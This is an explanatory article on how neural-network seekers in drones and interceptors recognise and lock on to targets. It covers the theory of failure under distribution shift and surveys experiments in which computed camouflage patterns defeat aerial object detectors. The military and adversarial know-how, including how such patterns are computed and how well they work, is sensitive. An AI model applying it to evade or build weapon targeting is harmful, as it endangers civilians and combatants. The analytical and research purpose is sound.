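# Adversarial camouflage and unfamiliar airframes as failure modes of learned terminal guidance

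## How a learned seeker finds and locks on to a target

Terminal guidance is the steering of a weapon in the last phase of its flight, when it homes on the target. Until then, a missile or drone can fly a pre-set course, use satellite navigation or obey an operator's commands. These methods bring it near the target, but rarely close enough to hit something small or moving. For the last few kilometres or seconds, the weapon needs its own sensor. Engineers have long used receivers that pick up radar echoes from the target, infrared seekers that steer towards heat, and cameras.

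Some newer weapons use a neural network to recognise the target in the sensor's images. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting many numerical weights on example images, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A terminal guidance system that recognises targets this way is called a learned seeker. Much of its appeal is that it can keep working when an enemy jams the radio link to the operator. Its weakness is that the training images limit what the network can recognise. The airframe is the physical body of an aircraft or drone, including its shape and outer surfaces. If someone repaints the airframe, changes its outline or builds a different one, the network may not respond as it did to the aircraft in its training images.

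### Following a marked object, or recognising a class

Press reports use "lock" and "AI targeting" for two rather different arrangements, and the difference decides how much paint and shape matter.

In a marked-target system, the operator recognises an object in the video and marks it on the screen, and software then follows that object and steers towards it. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, described this "target lock" to Business Insider in August 2026. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* and UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* both relay his account, so they count as one source. Operators often lose the signal shortly before impact, because of Russian jamming or because a steep dive breaks the antenna's contact with its satellite,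 and the drone then completes the approach alone.

The simplest lock-on software stores the patch of pixels that the operator marked and searches each new frame for the closest match, updating the stored patch as the view changes. Unusual paint matters much less here because it is already in the stored patch. The software can still fail if the stored patch slips from the target to its surroundings. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3, a Russian one-way attack drone, locked on to an armoured vehicle and then swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris. Such a slip would produce that kind of swerve, but footage cannot show the cause, and Western experts doubted at the time how automated the Lancet was.

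A learned seeker is not given a reference picture of its target. Its network has to find any member of a class, such as "attack drone", using only what it learned in training. The Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall trained its system on more than 10,000 videos of interceptions, according to Varenikova's 2026 New York Times report, *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia*. The weapon does not store its training images. They shape the network's weights, and the network computes its answer from those. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman, interviewed by the Ukrainian news agency UNN for *Without GPS and constant communication*, describes such software more loosely as comparing camera images with examples that someone uploaded beforehand, but his practical point holds: it does not "understand" the situation as an operator does. A person who sees a familiar drone in strange colours can reason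 from its course, its sound and the fact that a raid is under way, whereas the detector has only the pixels and whatever regularities it learned in training.

Real systems often mix the two arrangements. A network proposes an object, a person confirms it, and tracking software follows it. The tracking software may also contain a network trained on general footage, so even a marked-target system can depend partly on its training. Target acquisition depends entirely on the training images only when the network's recognition determines whether the weapon gets a target at all.

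### From image to lock

A camera sends a stream of still frames to a detector, a neural network that locates objects in images. For each frame, the detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, such as "attack drone, 0.83". The score resembles a probability, and developers can check on familiar images whether boxes scored 0.8 are right about eight times in ten. Even if they are, the same may not hold for images unlike the ones checked.

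The software then throws away every box whose score falls below a chosen threshold and passes on the rest. A lower threshold lets through more real targets but also more birds, clouds and bits of roof, while a higher one lets through fewer of both. A change in an aircraft's appearance can therefore matter without making the aircraft invisible to the network, because a score just below the threshold has the same effect on the weapon as a score of zero.

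A distant target covers only a handful of pixels and offers little detail, and the detector's score usually rises as the weapon approaches. In May 2025 a Ukrainian drone maker said that the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Equipment has improved since then, but any detector still gets useful pictures only for a limited time before the weapon locks on or flies past.

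Glare or a passing bird can cause a false detection in a single frame, so designers commonly require several detections over a short run of frames before the system locks on. Once locked, the system treats the object as its target and follows it from frame to frame. The software links each new bounding box to the previous ones, predicts where the object will be next, and can keep tracking through a few frames without a detection.

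The confirmation step has an arithmetic of its own, which a toy example brings out. Suppose that a lock needs at least 4 detections in 5 successive frames, and that the detector finds the target in each frame with probability *p*, whatever happened in the other frames. The chance of a lock is then

*P*(lock) = 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

where the first term covers the five ways of missing exactly one frame and the second covers five detections in a row. With *p* = 0.9 the terms are 0.33 and 0.59, and the chance of lock is about 0.92. With *p* = 0.5 they are 0.16 and 0.03, which gives about 0.19. The detection rate has fallen by a little under half and the chance of lock by about four fifths. The rule works in the other direction as well: if some harmless object triggers the detector in one frame out of ten, it passes the 4-of-5 test about once in 2,200 tries.

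This assumes that frames are independent, but real frames are not. Pictures taken a fraction of a second apart show the object from nearly the same angle in nearly the same light, so a detector that misses the target in one frame will probably miss it in the next. If all five frames were identical, the detector would find the target in all of them or in none, and the chance of lock would be *p*.

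| Detection rate per frame | Chance of lock if frames are independent | Chance of lock if frames are identical |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.10 |

Real footage will usually lie somewhere between the two columns, which softens the steep fall. A weapon on approach normally gets more than one run of five frames. If the runs are independent, at *p* = 0.5, three separate runs raise the chance of at least one lock from 0.19 to 0.46, and ten raise it to 0.87. If the detector keeps missing because of something constant, such as the paint, further tries add little until the view changes. Harmless objects (bottom row) present the same problem. If the detector mistakes a shape for a target once, it is likely to do so again a moment later, and then the confirmation rule gives much less protection than the once-in-2,200 figure suggests.

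Experimenters therefore can't calculate the number of failed interceptions directly from how much a pattern reduces the detection rate in the laboratory. They would also need to know the confirmation rule, the correlation between frames and the length of the approach, and they seldom have all three for a real weapon.

### Missed lock and false lock

The chain can fail by not accepting a real target (a missed lock) or by accepting something that is not a target (a false lock). Both can happen in one flight, when a weapon fails to lock on to its intended target and locks on to something else.

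Missed locks and false locks harm different people. When an interceptor misses its lock on an incoming attack drone, the drone can harm whoever is beneath it or at its destination, very often civilians on the defending side. When the weapon is itself the attacker, a missed lock harms the side that launched it, and possibly bystanders where the weapon comes down. A false lock harms people in or near the wrong object, who may be friendly soldiers, the crew of another aircraft, or civilians uninvolved in the engagement. A specialist in UNN's report gives the example of a drone that flies 200 kilometres by itself, develops an error on the way and becomes a threat to its own side or to civilians.

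The choice of threshold therefore affects performance and also shifts risk between groups of people whom the law treats differently. International humanitarian law obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A false lock on a civilian object bears directly on those duties, while a missed lock is usually a military failure.

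### What can change about a target

The training distribution is the range of appearances and conditions from which the training images were drawn, including the type of aircraft, its colour, the viewing angle, the sky and the camera. An image is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs from that range in a way that matters to the model. Every new photograph differs from the old ones somehow, but a new serial number on a tail is unlikely to matter. A white aircraft may matter a good deal if all the training examples were black, though this has to be tested because the answer can differ between networks.

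A target can move away from the training images through three kinds of change:

- A new surface leaves the shape as it was and alters colour, pattern or texture. Fresh paint does this, and so do soot, frost and a change of coating at the factory.
- A modified shape keeps the basic aircraft but alters its outline, for example through an added pod, an antenna or a different nose.
- A wholly new airframe is a different design, of which the training set may hold no example at all.

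Repainting is not necessarily the mildest of these changes. A new design with the general proportions of an old one may score high, while a repainted old one may not if the network had come to rely on colour. The three also differ in motive. Manufacturers introduce new airframes for range, cost or payload and may give no thought to detectors, so a target can be unfamiliar to a learned seeker without anyone intending it. Gaps in the training images can also cause false locks, because the seeker may assign a missing friendly or civilian aircraft to the class it most resembles.

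Dazzle paint and adversarial camouflage may both put an aircraft outside the training distribution, but only adversarial camouflage is computed to make a particular model fail. Dazzle paint consists of bold contrasting shapes painted by hand. The name comes from the First World War, when navies painted ships this way to make their course and speed harder to judge. Any effect dazzle paint has on a given network is a matter of luck, whereas adversarial camouflage is the result of a search for the surface changes that hurt that network most. Evidence about one is therefore weak evidence about the other, and a viewer can't tell from a photograph of a strangely painted drone which of the two it shows.

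### How much the weapon does without a person

Autonomous weapons are usually defined as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without human intervention. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that American policy also classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not by technical sophistication. Whether a learned seeker meets the definition depends largely on when the person gives the order.

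With SkyFall's system, the pilot gives the order to track a target late in the process. Varenikova watched a test against a replica of a Shahed, the attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. The network found the replica before the pilot could and drew a green square around it. The pilot flew closer until the silhouette was clear, ordered the system to track it, let go of the controls, and at the end pressed a button for the final strike. In this sequence, a missed detection deprives the pilot of an early cue, while a false one is still checked by eye before the pilot orders the system to track it.

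Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, describes how the system engages a target in *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*, a June 2026 report by the outlet Censor.NET. The operator sees target movements in real time, selects a target and commands the strike. The system then flies there, recognises the Shahed and locks on by itself. Fedorov says 95 per cent of the process is automated, but the figure comes without an explanation of how it was calculated, and he has an interest in promoting the national programme. If his description is right, the operator authorises the attack before the network has recognised anything, and the network determines which object the weapon hits. The authorisation therefore cannot prevent a false lock, which would happen afterwards.

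The chair of the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons drew the same distinction in a 2026 session, according to the UN's automatic transcript, which is not an official record. The chair separated a specific group of targets, chosen by the people planning or carrying out the attack, from a class of targets within which the system determines what to engage. Under the group's working characterisation, only a weapon that can determine its own targets within a class counts as autonomous, whatever its designers intended.

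Claims that some drones already attack without human approval are harder to assess. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War relayed a report of a Russian drone that detects, classifies and selects targets and needs no operator to authorise the strike. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses an allegation by a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, that ten drones searched for and killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test around mid-2024. Kyiv has not confirmed it. The same article says Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception, which is hard to reconcile with Fedorov's account. The rule may cover the decision to attack and not the steering, but the article does not say. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, is also inconsistent. It states that no one has fielded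 true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but also that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems. It describes automatic target recognition as already routine in Ukraine. The safest reading is that target recognition by neural networks is now common, that a person usually still chooses the target or approves the strike, and that the exceptions are reported but unproven. A News adds that public information does not always establish how far a person was involved in a given attack.

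Manufacturers and armed forces usually keep the weights, training images, thresholds and confirmation rules of fielded seekers secret because an enemy would study them. Most of the evidence on how such seekers fail therefore comes from stand-ins, such as openly available detectors, public or simulated images, and model aircraft. Stand-ins can show that a kind of failure exists and what causes it, but not how often a fielded weapon fails that way. This uncertainty is especially large for adversarial camouflage because the pattern is computed against one particular model. Its effect on a secret model depends on transfer, the degree to which a pattern computed against one model also affects another. An unfamiliar airframe does not depend on transfer, since it is new to every network that has not trained on it, but how much the novelty matters can still vary between networks.

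## Why models fail on what they were not trained on

Developers usually decide whether to trust a neural network by testing it on labelled images held back from training. If later images come from the same distribution, the network's error rate on them will be close to its rate on the held-back images, and holding back more images makes the estimate more precise. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) starts from the weak point of this argument, its assumption that the distribution stays fixed. If a detector finds 95 per cent of the dark, delta-winged drones in held-back images, that figure applies only to such drones, filmed by similar cameras under similar skies. It does not apply to a white drone, and the held-back images cannot be used to estimate the detection rate for one.

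### A bound on the error after a change

Ben-David and colleagues asked what can still be proved when the distribution changes. They call the training side the source domain, S, and the side that matters later the target domain, T, which here has nothing to do with a weapon's target. Take a classifier *h* from the family *H* of all classifiers that the training could have produced. Its error rates on the two sides, ε_S(*h*) and ε_T(*h*), obey

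ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½ *d*(S, T) + λ

The source error ε_S(*h*) is what ordinary testing measures. The divergence *d*(S, T) depends on how often two classifiers from the family can disagree with each other:

*d*(S, T) = 2 × the largest value, over all pairs *h*, *h*′ in *H*, of |P_S(*h* ≠ *h*′) − P_T(*h* ≠ *h*′)|

It is large when two classifiers agree on the training images but disagree on the new ones. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier achieves on the two domains.

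Suppose every attack drone in the training images is dark and triangular, and nothing else in them is either. A classifier that looks only for darkness and one that looks only for triangles then agree on every training image, and both have a source error of zero. If the new images all show white triangular drones, the two classifiers always disagree, so the divergence reaches its maximum of 2, half of it is 1, and the bound allows an error rate of up to 100 per cent. λ is still zero because the triangle classifier is right on both sets of images, but the training images provide no basis for choosing it over the darkness classifier.

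A large λ is a worse problem. Suppose half the objects the seeker sees are new attack drones, half are light civilian aircraft, and the two look identical at the camera's resolution. Any classifier gets at least half of them wrong, so λ is at least 0.5. Neither better use of the old images nor new images from the same camera can help. Only a better sensor, a closer view or another source of information can separate the two. It is therefore worth finding out which of the two problems a new airframe presents before paying for more training.

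The theorem is much less useful as a calculator. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate this kind of divergence from unlabelled pictures, essentially by training a classifier to tell old images from new ones and seeing how well it does, but nobody has pictures of an airframe before it first appears. Estimating from a finite sample also adds a penalty to the bound:

4 √[(2*D* log 2*m* + log(2/δ)) / *m*]

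Here *m* is the number of unlabelled images from each domain, δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails, and *D* is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the family of classifiers can produce. If *D* is one million, which is modest for a modern network, and there are a hundred million images from each domain, the penalty alone is about 2.5. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is then uninformative. The bound is also for yes-or-no classification, which is simpler than finding an object in a frame.

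The theoretical bound on error is an upper limit, so a high value allows for failure but doesn't predict it. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Military Academy, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that patterns missing from a drone's database "would certainly have an effect" on its detector. The theory supports only the weaker claim that they may have an effect. A detector that learned to rely on outlines might hardly respond to new paint, and whether it relies on them depends on its training.

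### What a network picks up instead of shape

The darkness classifier is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that predicts the label in its training images but has no necessary connection with the object. Training does not penalise the shortcut, because it gives right answers on those images.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made the idea famous with an experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a CNN, or convolutional neural network, builds its answer up from small patches of the image. Geirhos and colleagues used software to lay the texture of one object over the shape of another, such as elephant skin on a cat, and showed 1,280 of these hybrids to people and to four networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per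 cent of the time. The standard network ResNet-50 chose it 22.1 per cent of the time, and the other three ranged from 17.2 to 42.9 per cent.

They then retrained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which software had redone every picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface texture no longer predicted the label. Its preference for shape rose from 22 to 81 per cent. The network's design had not changed, so the preference must have come from the training images. Ordinary photographs encourage a preference for texture because small patches are often enough to identify the label. In a related test, a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain an outline, still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ImageNet pictures.

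Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the texture-bias claim in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that the hybrids spread texture over the background as well as the object, and that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons. They removed one cue at a time, instead of setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. An older-style ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed texture away, and 83 per cent when they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of the object, it kept only 28 per cent, against 76 per cent for people. On this evidence, the network depends mainly on local shape, such as the shape of an ear or a wheel. Shuffling also creates seams that ordinary photographs do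 not contain, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar look of the picture and not from the lost shape.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people often could not tell what the hybrids' textures were meant to be. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, participants scored 0.29 for the textures and 0.73 for the shapes. They also point out that the usual "shape bias" score is a ratio, so a model that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. A model's score can therefore rise just because it has become worse at recognising textures.

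Training also matters a good deal in the newer results. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 kept 62 per cent of its accuracy under the fine shuffle when trained with a modern recipe, up from 28 per cent. Several compact designs, including MobileNet, still depended heavily on local shape, which is a problem for small weapons because their onboard computers favour compact networks. Models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture than models for everyday photographs did, which is another reason not to apply conclusions from everyday photographs to images of aircraft.

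Large general-purpose models show a stronger preference for shape on the original hybrids. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) cites a figure of 87 per cent for a 22-billion-weight vision transformer, a newer design that relates all parts of an image to one another. But a larger model does not always have a stronger preference for shape. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) tested CLIP, a family of models that learn by matching pictures to captions, and found a shape bias of 0.54 in a larger version and 0.63 in a smaller one.

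The effect of fine-tuning, which means training such a model further on a narrow task, matters more for a seeker. One CLIP model in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) had a shape bias of 59.8 per cent as released and 32.1 per cent after fine-tuning on ImageNet. All these scores have the faults that Kim and colleagues describe, but a fall of that size within one model family is hard to attribute to the test alone. A developer who fine-tunes a broad model on a few thousand frames of one drone could lose much of the breadth that made the model attractive. The effect also depends on the method. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* reports that fine-tuning on pictures and captions, in the style of CLIP's original training, kept the shape bias.

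The sky is a likely shortcut for a seeker, because footage of interceptions shows most targets against it, often in the same weather and at the same hour. These experiments cannot confirm that, because Geirhos and colleagues chose pictures of objects on white backgrounds, and Burgert and colleagues suppressed shape, texture and colour but not the setting. The case for a background shortcut rests on the general principle that a network can use any cue that accompanies the label throughout training.

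### Natural and adversarial shift

A natural shift is a change in the world that happens for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a factory switching to a cheaper coating, winter arriving, or a designer lengthening a wing to carry more fuel. In an adversarial shift, somebody looks for the change that hurts the model most. Natural shift is therefore measured by the average error over the images the changed world produces, and adversarial shift by the maximum error over the changes the adversary can make.

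A detector can perform very well against natural variety and still fail almost always against a determined opponent. Suppose it misses an aircraft under one paint scheme in a hundred and finds it under all the others. Someone who repaints for unrelated reasons has a 1 per cent chance of choosing a bad scheme. Someone who can test random schemes against the detector has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding a bad one within 500 attempts, and will then use it on every aircraft. The detector's error rate is thus 1 per cent under natural repainting and close to 100 per cent under a search. An opponent without access to the detector has to search against a stand-in and rely on the result transferring to the real one.

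Robustness to an adversary does not carry over to natural shift. An adversarial search covers only a defined set of changes, such as patterns on the surface of one airframe, so withstanding every pattern in that set is not evidence that a detector will recognize a different airframe. A new wing shape may seem a milder change than the worst pattern and still be of a kind the hardening did not cover.

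Ben-David and colleagues assume independent samples from a fixed target domain, which suits natural shift much better than shift caused by an opponent. Their inequality still holds for whatever images the opponent causes, but the estimate of the divergence fails because it comes from pictures taken before the opponent acted. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that developers retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, the painters change the scheme, and the cycle starts again.

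Some cases fall between natural shift and adversarial optimisation. Dazzle paint is deliberate, but no one has optimised it against a model. If units copy the paint schemes of vehicles that survived, they carry out a slow and noisy search without a computer. The risk is then higher than the average over random schemes suggests and, at least for a while, lower than the worst case.

### Known labels for unknown objects

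In the cases so far, the correct label has been on the detector's list, but the object has looked unfamiliar. A new type of aircraft may have no label on that list. In *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*, Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017) call a test closed-set when every object in it belongs to a class the detector saw in training, and open-set when new classes appear. Most benchmarks are closed-set, while conditions in wartime airspace are open-set.

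A three-way division credited to Scheirer and colleagues helps explain the problem. Known classes, such as "attack drone", have labelled examples in training. Known unknowns are things the developers collected as examples of what to reject, perhaps birds, balloons and airliners. Unknown unknowns are absent from training. Developers can train a detector to reject known unknowns but not unknown unknowns, because they have no examples of the latter. Adding pictures of one unknown unknown to the training set makes it a known unknown, but the others are still missing.

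The arithmetic inside a typical detector explains what happens to an object that nobody anticipated. For each region of the image the network computes a raw score *z* for every known class and one for "background", and converts them into confidences:

confidence in class *k* = exp(*z*_k) / sum of exp(*z*_j) over all classes *j*

The confidences for a region always add up to 1. There is no entry for unfamiliar objects, so all the confidence is divided among the known classes and background, whatever the region contains. The detector ignores the object if background gets most of the confidence, but reports an attack drone, possibly with high confidence, if that class does.

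A network may ignore an object it was not trained on or give it a familiar label, and the consequence depends on what the object is. Ignoring a new attack drone is a missed lock, while ignoring a new weather balloon does no harm. Labelling the balloon "attack drone" is a false lock. The same label is correct for a new attack drone, but the network gets it right only because the drone happens to resemble the old ones in the features the network uses. A single gap in the training set can therefore cause missed locks on one unfamiliar aircraft and false locks on another.

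Miller and colleagues tested a detector called SSD for forced labels on 30,000 computer-generated images of indoor scenes. The scenes held 182 kinds of object, 100 of which were missing from the detector's training classes. At the setting that best balanced finding objects against labelling them correctly, SSD put known labels on unknown objects 18,331 times. In a photograph from a real campus, it labelled a drinks shelf as a refrigerator four times. Discarding low-confidence detections removed a correct detection of a person but kept most of the false refrigerator detections. These counts are a poor guide to how a seeker would perform, because SSD is an old detector and was not tested on battlefield images. But forced labels result from closed-set training itself, not from a weakness specific to SSD.

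The refrigerators survived the filter because a network's uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose among the known labels, not whether the input belongs to any of them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this argument in general form in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog a truck if the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars. Checking the network's internal features instead has a related problem, since training gives the network no reason to form features that set dogs apart.

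In one experiment, a small network was trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The test was whether pictures of dogs could be detected by how far their features inside the network lay from those of the training classes. The score was 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The features for dogs lay in the same region as those for cats. The pairing was deliberately hard, but it is a fair analogue of a new aircraft that resembles a familiar one.

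### Military buses and school buses

A network that generalises better could also detect things it shouldn't. De Cubber told RFE/RL that if developers train a model on military buses, "you wouldn't want it to generalize the detection to school buses."

Researchers on out-of-distribution detection distinguish two kinds of change. A covariate shift alters an object's appearance but not its correct label, as when an army repaints its bus. A semantic shift introduces a new class, as when a school bus drives past a detector that was trained on none. The developer wants the detector to keep the same label under a covariate shift and to withhold it under a semantic shift. But the detector has only pixels to work from, and the two changes may look nearly the same, since each can appear as a vehicle of familiar shape in an unfamiliar colour.

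If every military bus in the training images is green and there are no other buses, a detector that ignores colour and one that depends on it can both fit those images perfectly. On new images, the first finds a repainted military bus but also marks a school bus, while the second leaves the school bus alone but misses the repainted military one. Choosing between them requires a judgement about what makes a bus military, which people have to supply.

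Training a network to rely on shape helps against paint, but it does not protect a civilian vehicle with the same outline as a target, or a friendly drone shaped like a hostile one. It may put them at greater risk if colour or markings were what protected them. This limits the advice many readers took from Geirhos and colleagues, to make networks rely on shape as people do. People can also use context in these cases, which a detector scoring one region of one frame largely lacks.

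Developers can collect pictures of school buses and label them as things to reject. This is the right step for every protected object that somebody thinks of, but it misses the rest. Labelling doesn't help when a military bus and a school bus are the same model in the same paint, because λ is then large for any detector that uses only the image.

### Whether a system can learn to flag the unfamiliar

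A system that cannot identify an unfamiliar aircraft might still detect that it is unfamiliar and hand the decision to a person. Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors are meant to do this. Testing can measure how well these monitors perform, and there is also mathematical work on whether any method could succeed when trained only on images of familiar things.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call such detection learnable if some method can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable error in every situation within a stated range, given enough training images. They prove that this is impossible if the range is unrestricted, because the same image can come from a familiar object or an unfamiliar one, and no rule can classify both correctly. They also find that, even without this overlap, detection can be impossible to learn for families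 of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, a condition that normally suffices for ordinary learning.

"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" also has positive results. For simple, fully connected networks, when familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap, detecting unfamiliar inputs is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but there are about 10 to the power 9,864 possible greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels. Learnability also describes what happens as the training set grows without limit, so the result gives little assurance to a developer with ten thousand videos. More usefully, the paper shows that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. It concludes that no single detection method should be expected to work everywhere.

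Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use a weaker definition of learnability. They count OOD detection as learnable if a method always reaches a good answer, even if nobody can say beforehand how many images it will need. Their results depend heavily on their assumptions.

| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar images | Learnable in the weaker sense? | Can anyone fix the number of images beforehand? |
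|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | No | No |
| A known minimum distance separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar images fill a region of limited, known size |
| They never overlap, and one of the two distributions thins out smoothly at a known rate | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| They never overlap, and the familiar images fill a region without dents or holes | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
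| The same, and the familiar images do not pile up on the region's edge | Yes | No |

The top row also disproves Fang and colleagues' conjecture that ordinary learnability would be enough once a perfect rule existed. Suppose every point between 0 and 1 is familiar except one, and all the unfamiliar cases fall on that point. No finite number of familiar examples reveals where it is. Garov and Chaudhuri show that, without further assumptions, every method has some situation in which its expected error is at least α(1 − α), where α is the share of unfamiliar cases. If one object in ten is unfamiliar, that minimum is 9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a monitor that never raises an alarm.

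These are worst-case theorems, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods do better because real data and benchmarks are easier than the worst case. That is plausible for natural shift, but an opponent who paints an aircraft to resemble something familiar is trying to remove the separation on which the favourable results depend.

At long range, a light aircraft and an attack drone may each cover the same few pixels. This is the overlap case, and no monitor working from that image can tell them apart. As the weapon closes in, the images become distinct and a monitor may be able to learn the difference, but a person has less time to act on the warning.

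## Experiments with patterns designed to defeat detectors

Adversarial camouflage can be computed because a detector's confidence score depends on the pixels of the object in view. A person with a copy of the network can calculate which changes to the object's surface would lower the score. Repeating the calculation over many pictures, taken from different angles and in different light, gives one pattern that lowers the score in most of them. Some researchers compute a patch, a flat panel that goes on or beside the object, and others compute a texture for its whole surface. In a digital test, they paste the pattern into photographs or computer-generated scenes. In a physical test, they print it, attach it to something and film the result.

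Most experiments are white-box, meaning that the attacker has complete knowledge of the detector, including its weights. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) justify this assumption by arguing that a detector may come from openly published code, or that an enemy may obtain one and reverse-engineer it. They add that it represents the worst case for the defender. In a black-box test, the attacker computes the pattern against models they can obtain and then tries it on a model they cannot examine. This is closer to the situation of an army facing a secret seeker, unless the army has captured one or the manufacturer built it on a public network.

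It also matters whether these experiments include a size-matched control, which is a pattern of the same size, in the same place, that nobody computed against the model. Any panel on a car's roof hides part of the car and makes it look less like the cars in the training images, so some detections will fail whatever is printed on the panel. Subtracting the control's effect leaves the part that the computation added. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) argues that a detector's failure rate is hard to interpret without such a control, and its results support this. The control also shows roughly what a bold pattern chosen by eye would do, which matters for judging the dazzle paint on trucks in Ukraine.

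### Patterns pasted into images

Early work on overhead images was mostly digital. In 2020 den Hollander and colleagues computed patches to conceal objects from an aerial detector, but did not print them. Shrestha and colleagues reported that the effect weakened as the simulated camera moved away. In 2021 Lu and colleagues pointed out that a patch small enough not to cover a small aircraft is too small to affect a large one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) describes an attempt to make patches that would hide aircraft from aerial detectors in the physical world.

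A year later, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) moved the pattern from the target to the ground around it in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, and claimed it transferred well between several aerial detectors. *CBA* (2023) developed the same idea. These patterns exploit the background cues discussed in the previous section. They must lie on the ground beside the target, so they have no counterpart for an aircraft in the air.

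A newer digital test shows how much a control can change the interpretation of a result. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) computed and tested patches on the same detector, YOLOv3, an older model that they had trained further on overhead pictures of cars. They measured its performance by mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding the right objects and penalises false detections.

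| Pattern and position | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No pattern | 56.2 |
| Random pattern on the roof | 20.0 |
| Computed pattern on the roof | 6.0 |
| Random pattern around the car | 27.3 |
| Computed pattern around the car | 7.5 |

The computed roof pattern lowered the detector's score by 50 points, and a random pattern lowered it by 36. The computation made a larger difference to the detector's average confidence in the cars, which fell by 73 per cent with the computed pattern and 29 per cent with the random one. Both measures are legitimate, but seeing only one of them, without the random control, could give a reader a very different idea of how powerful the method is. Simulated rain, fog and other weather lowered the detector's score from 56.2 to 34.2 without any attack.

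Some researchers cover an object's whole surface with an adversarial texture, because a flat patch may be hidden or badly foreshortened from some angles. In 2025 Liang and colleagues published a texture designed to work under changing viewpoints and light. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues covered a car in a driving simulator with a texture computed against four detectors of different designs at once, then tested it on other detectors. They counted a success whenever the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50 per cent. In simulation the success rate was 76.8 per cent on the four attacked detectors. On unseen detectors it was 82.1 per cent for convolutional networks and 80.0 per cent for vision transformers.

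### Printed patterns on real cars

Two groups have printed patterns, put them on real vehicles and filmed them from above, and their results could hardly be further apart.

Du and colleagues attacked a YOLOv3 car detector at two sites. They filmed a side street from a tenth floor, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They computed each pattern using photographs of the site where they would use it, then attached the prints to three cars. The patterns lowered each car's average score by 25 to 80 per cent in the paper's tables, though the upper figure in the text is 85. In one image, a car's score fell from 0.91 to 0.29. Patterns on the roof worked better than patterns on the ground, the reverse of the result in digital tests.

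The dataset has more than 7,000 frames, but successive frames of a parked car are nearly identical, so the evidence comes down to three cars in two places on a handful of occasions. In the car park, the average score fell by 79 per cent for a blue car in shade and by 25 per cent for a white car in sunlight, and it is unclear whether the colour or the light caused the difference.

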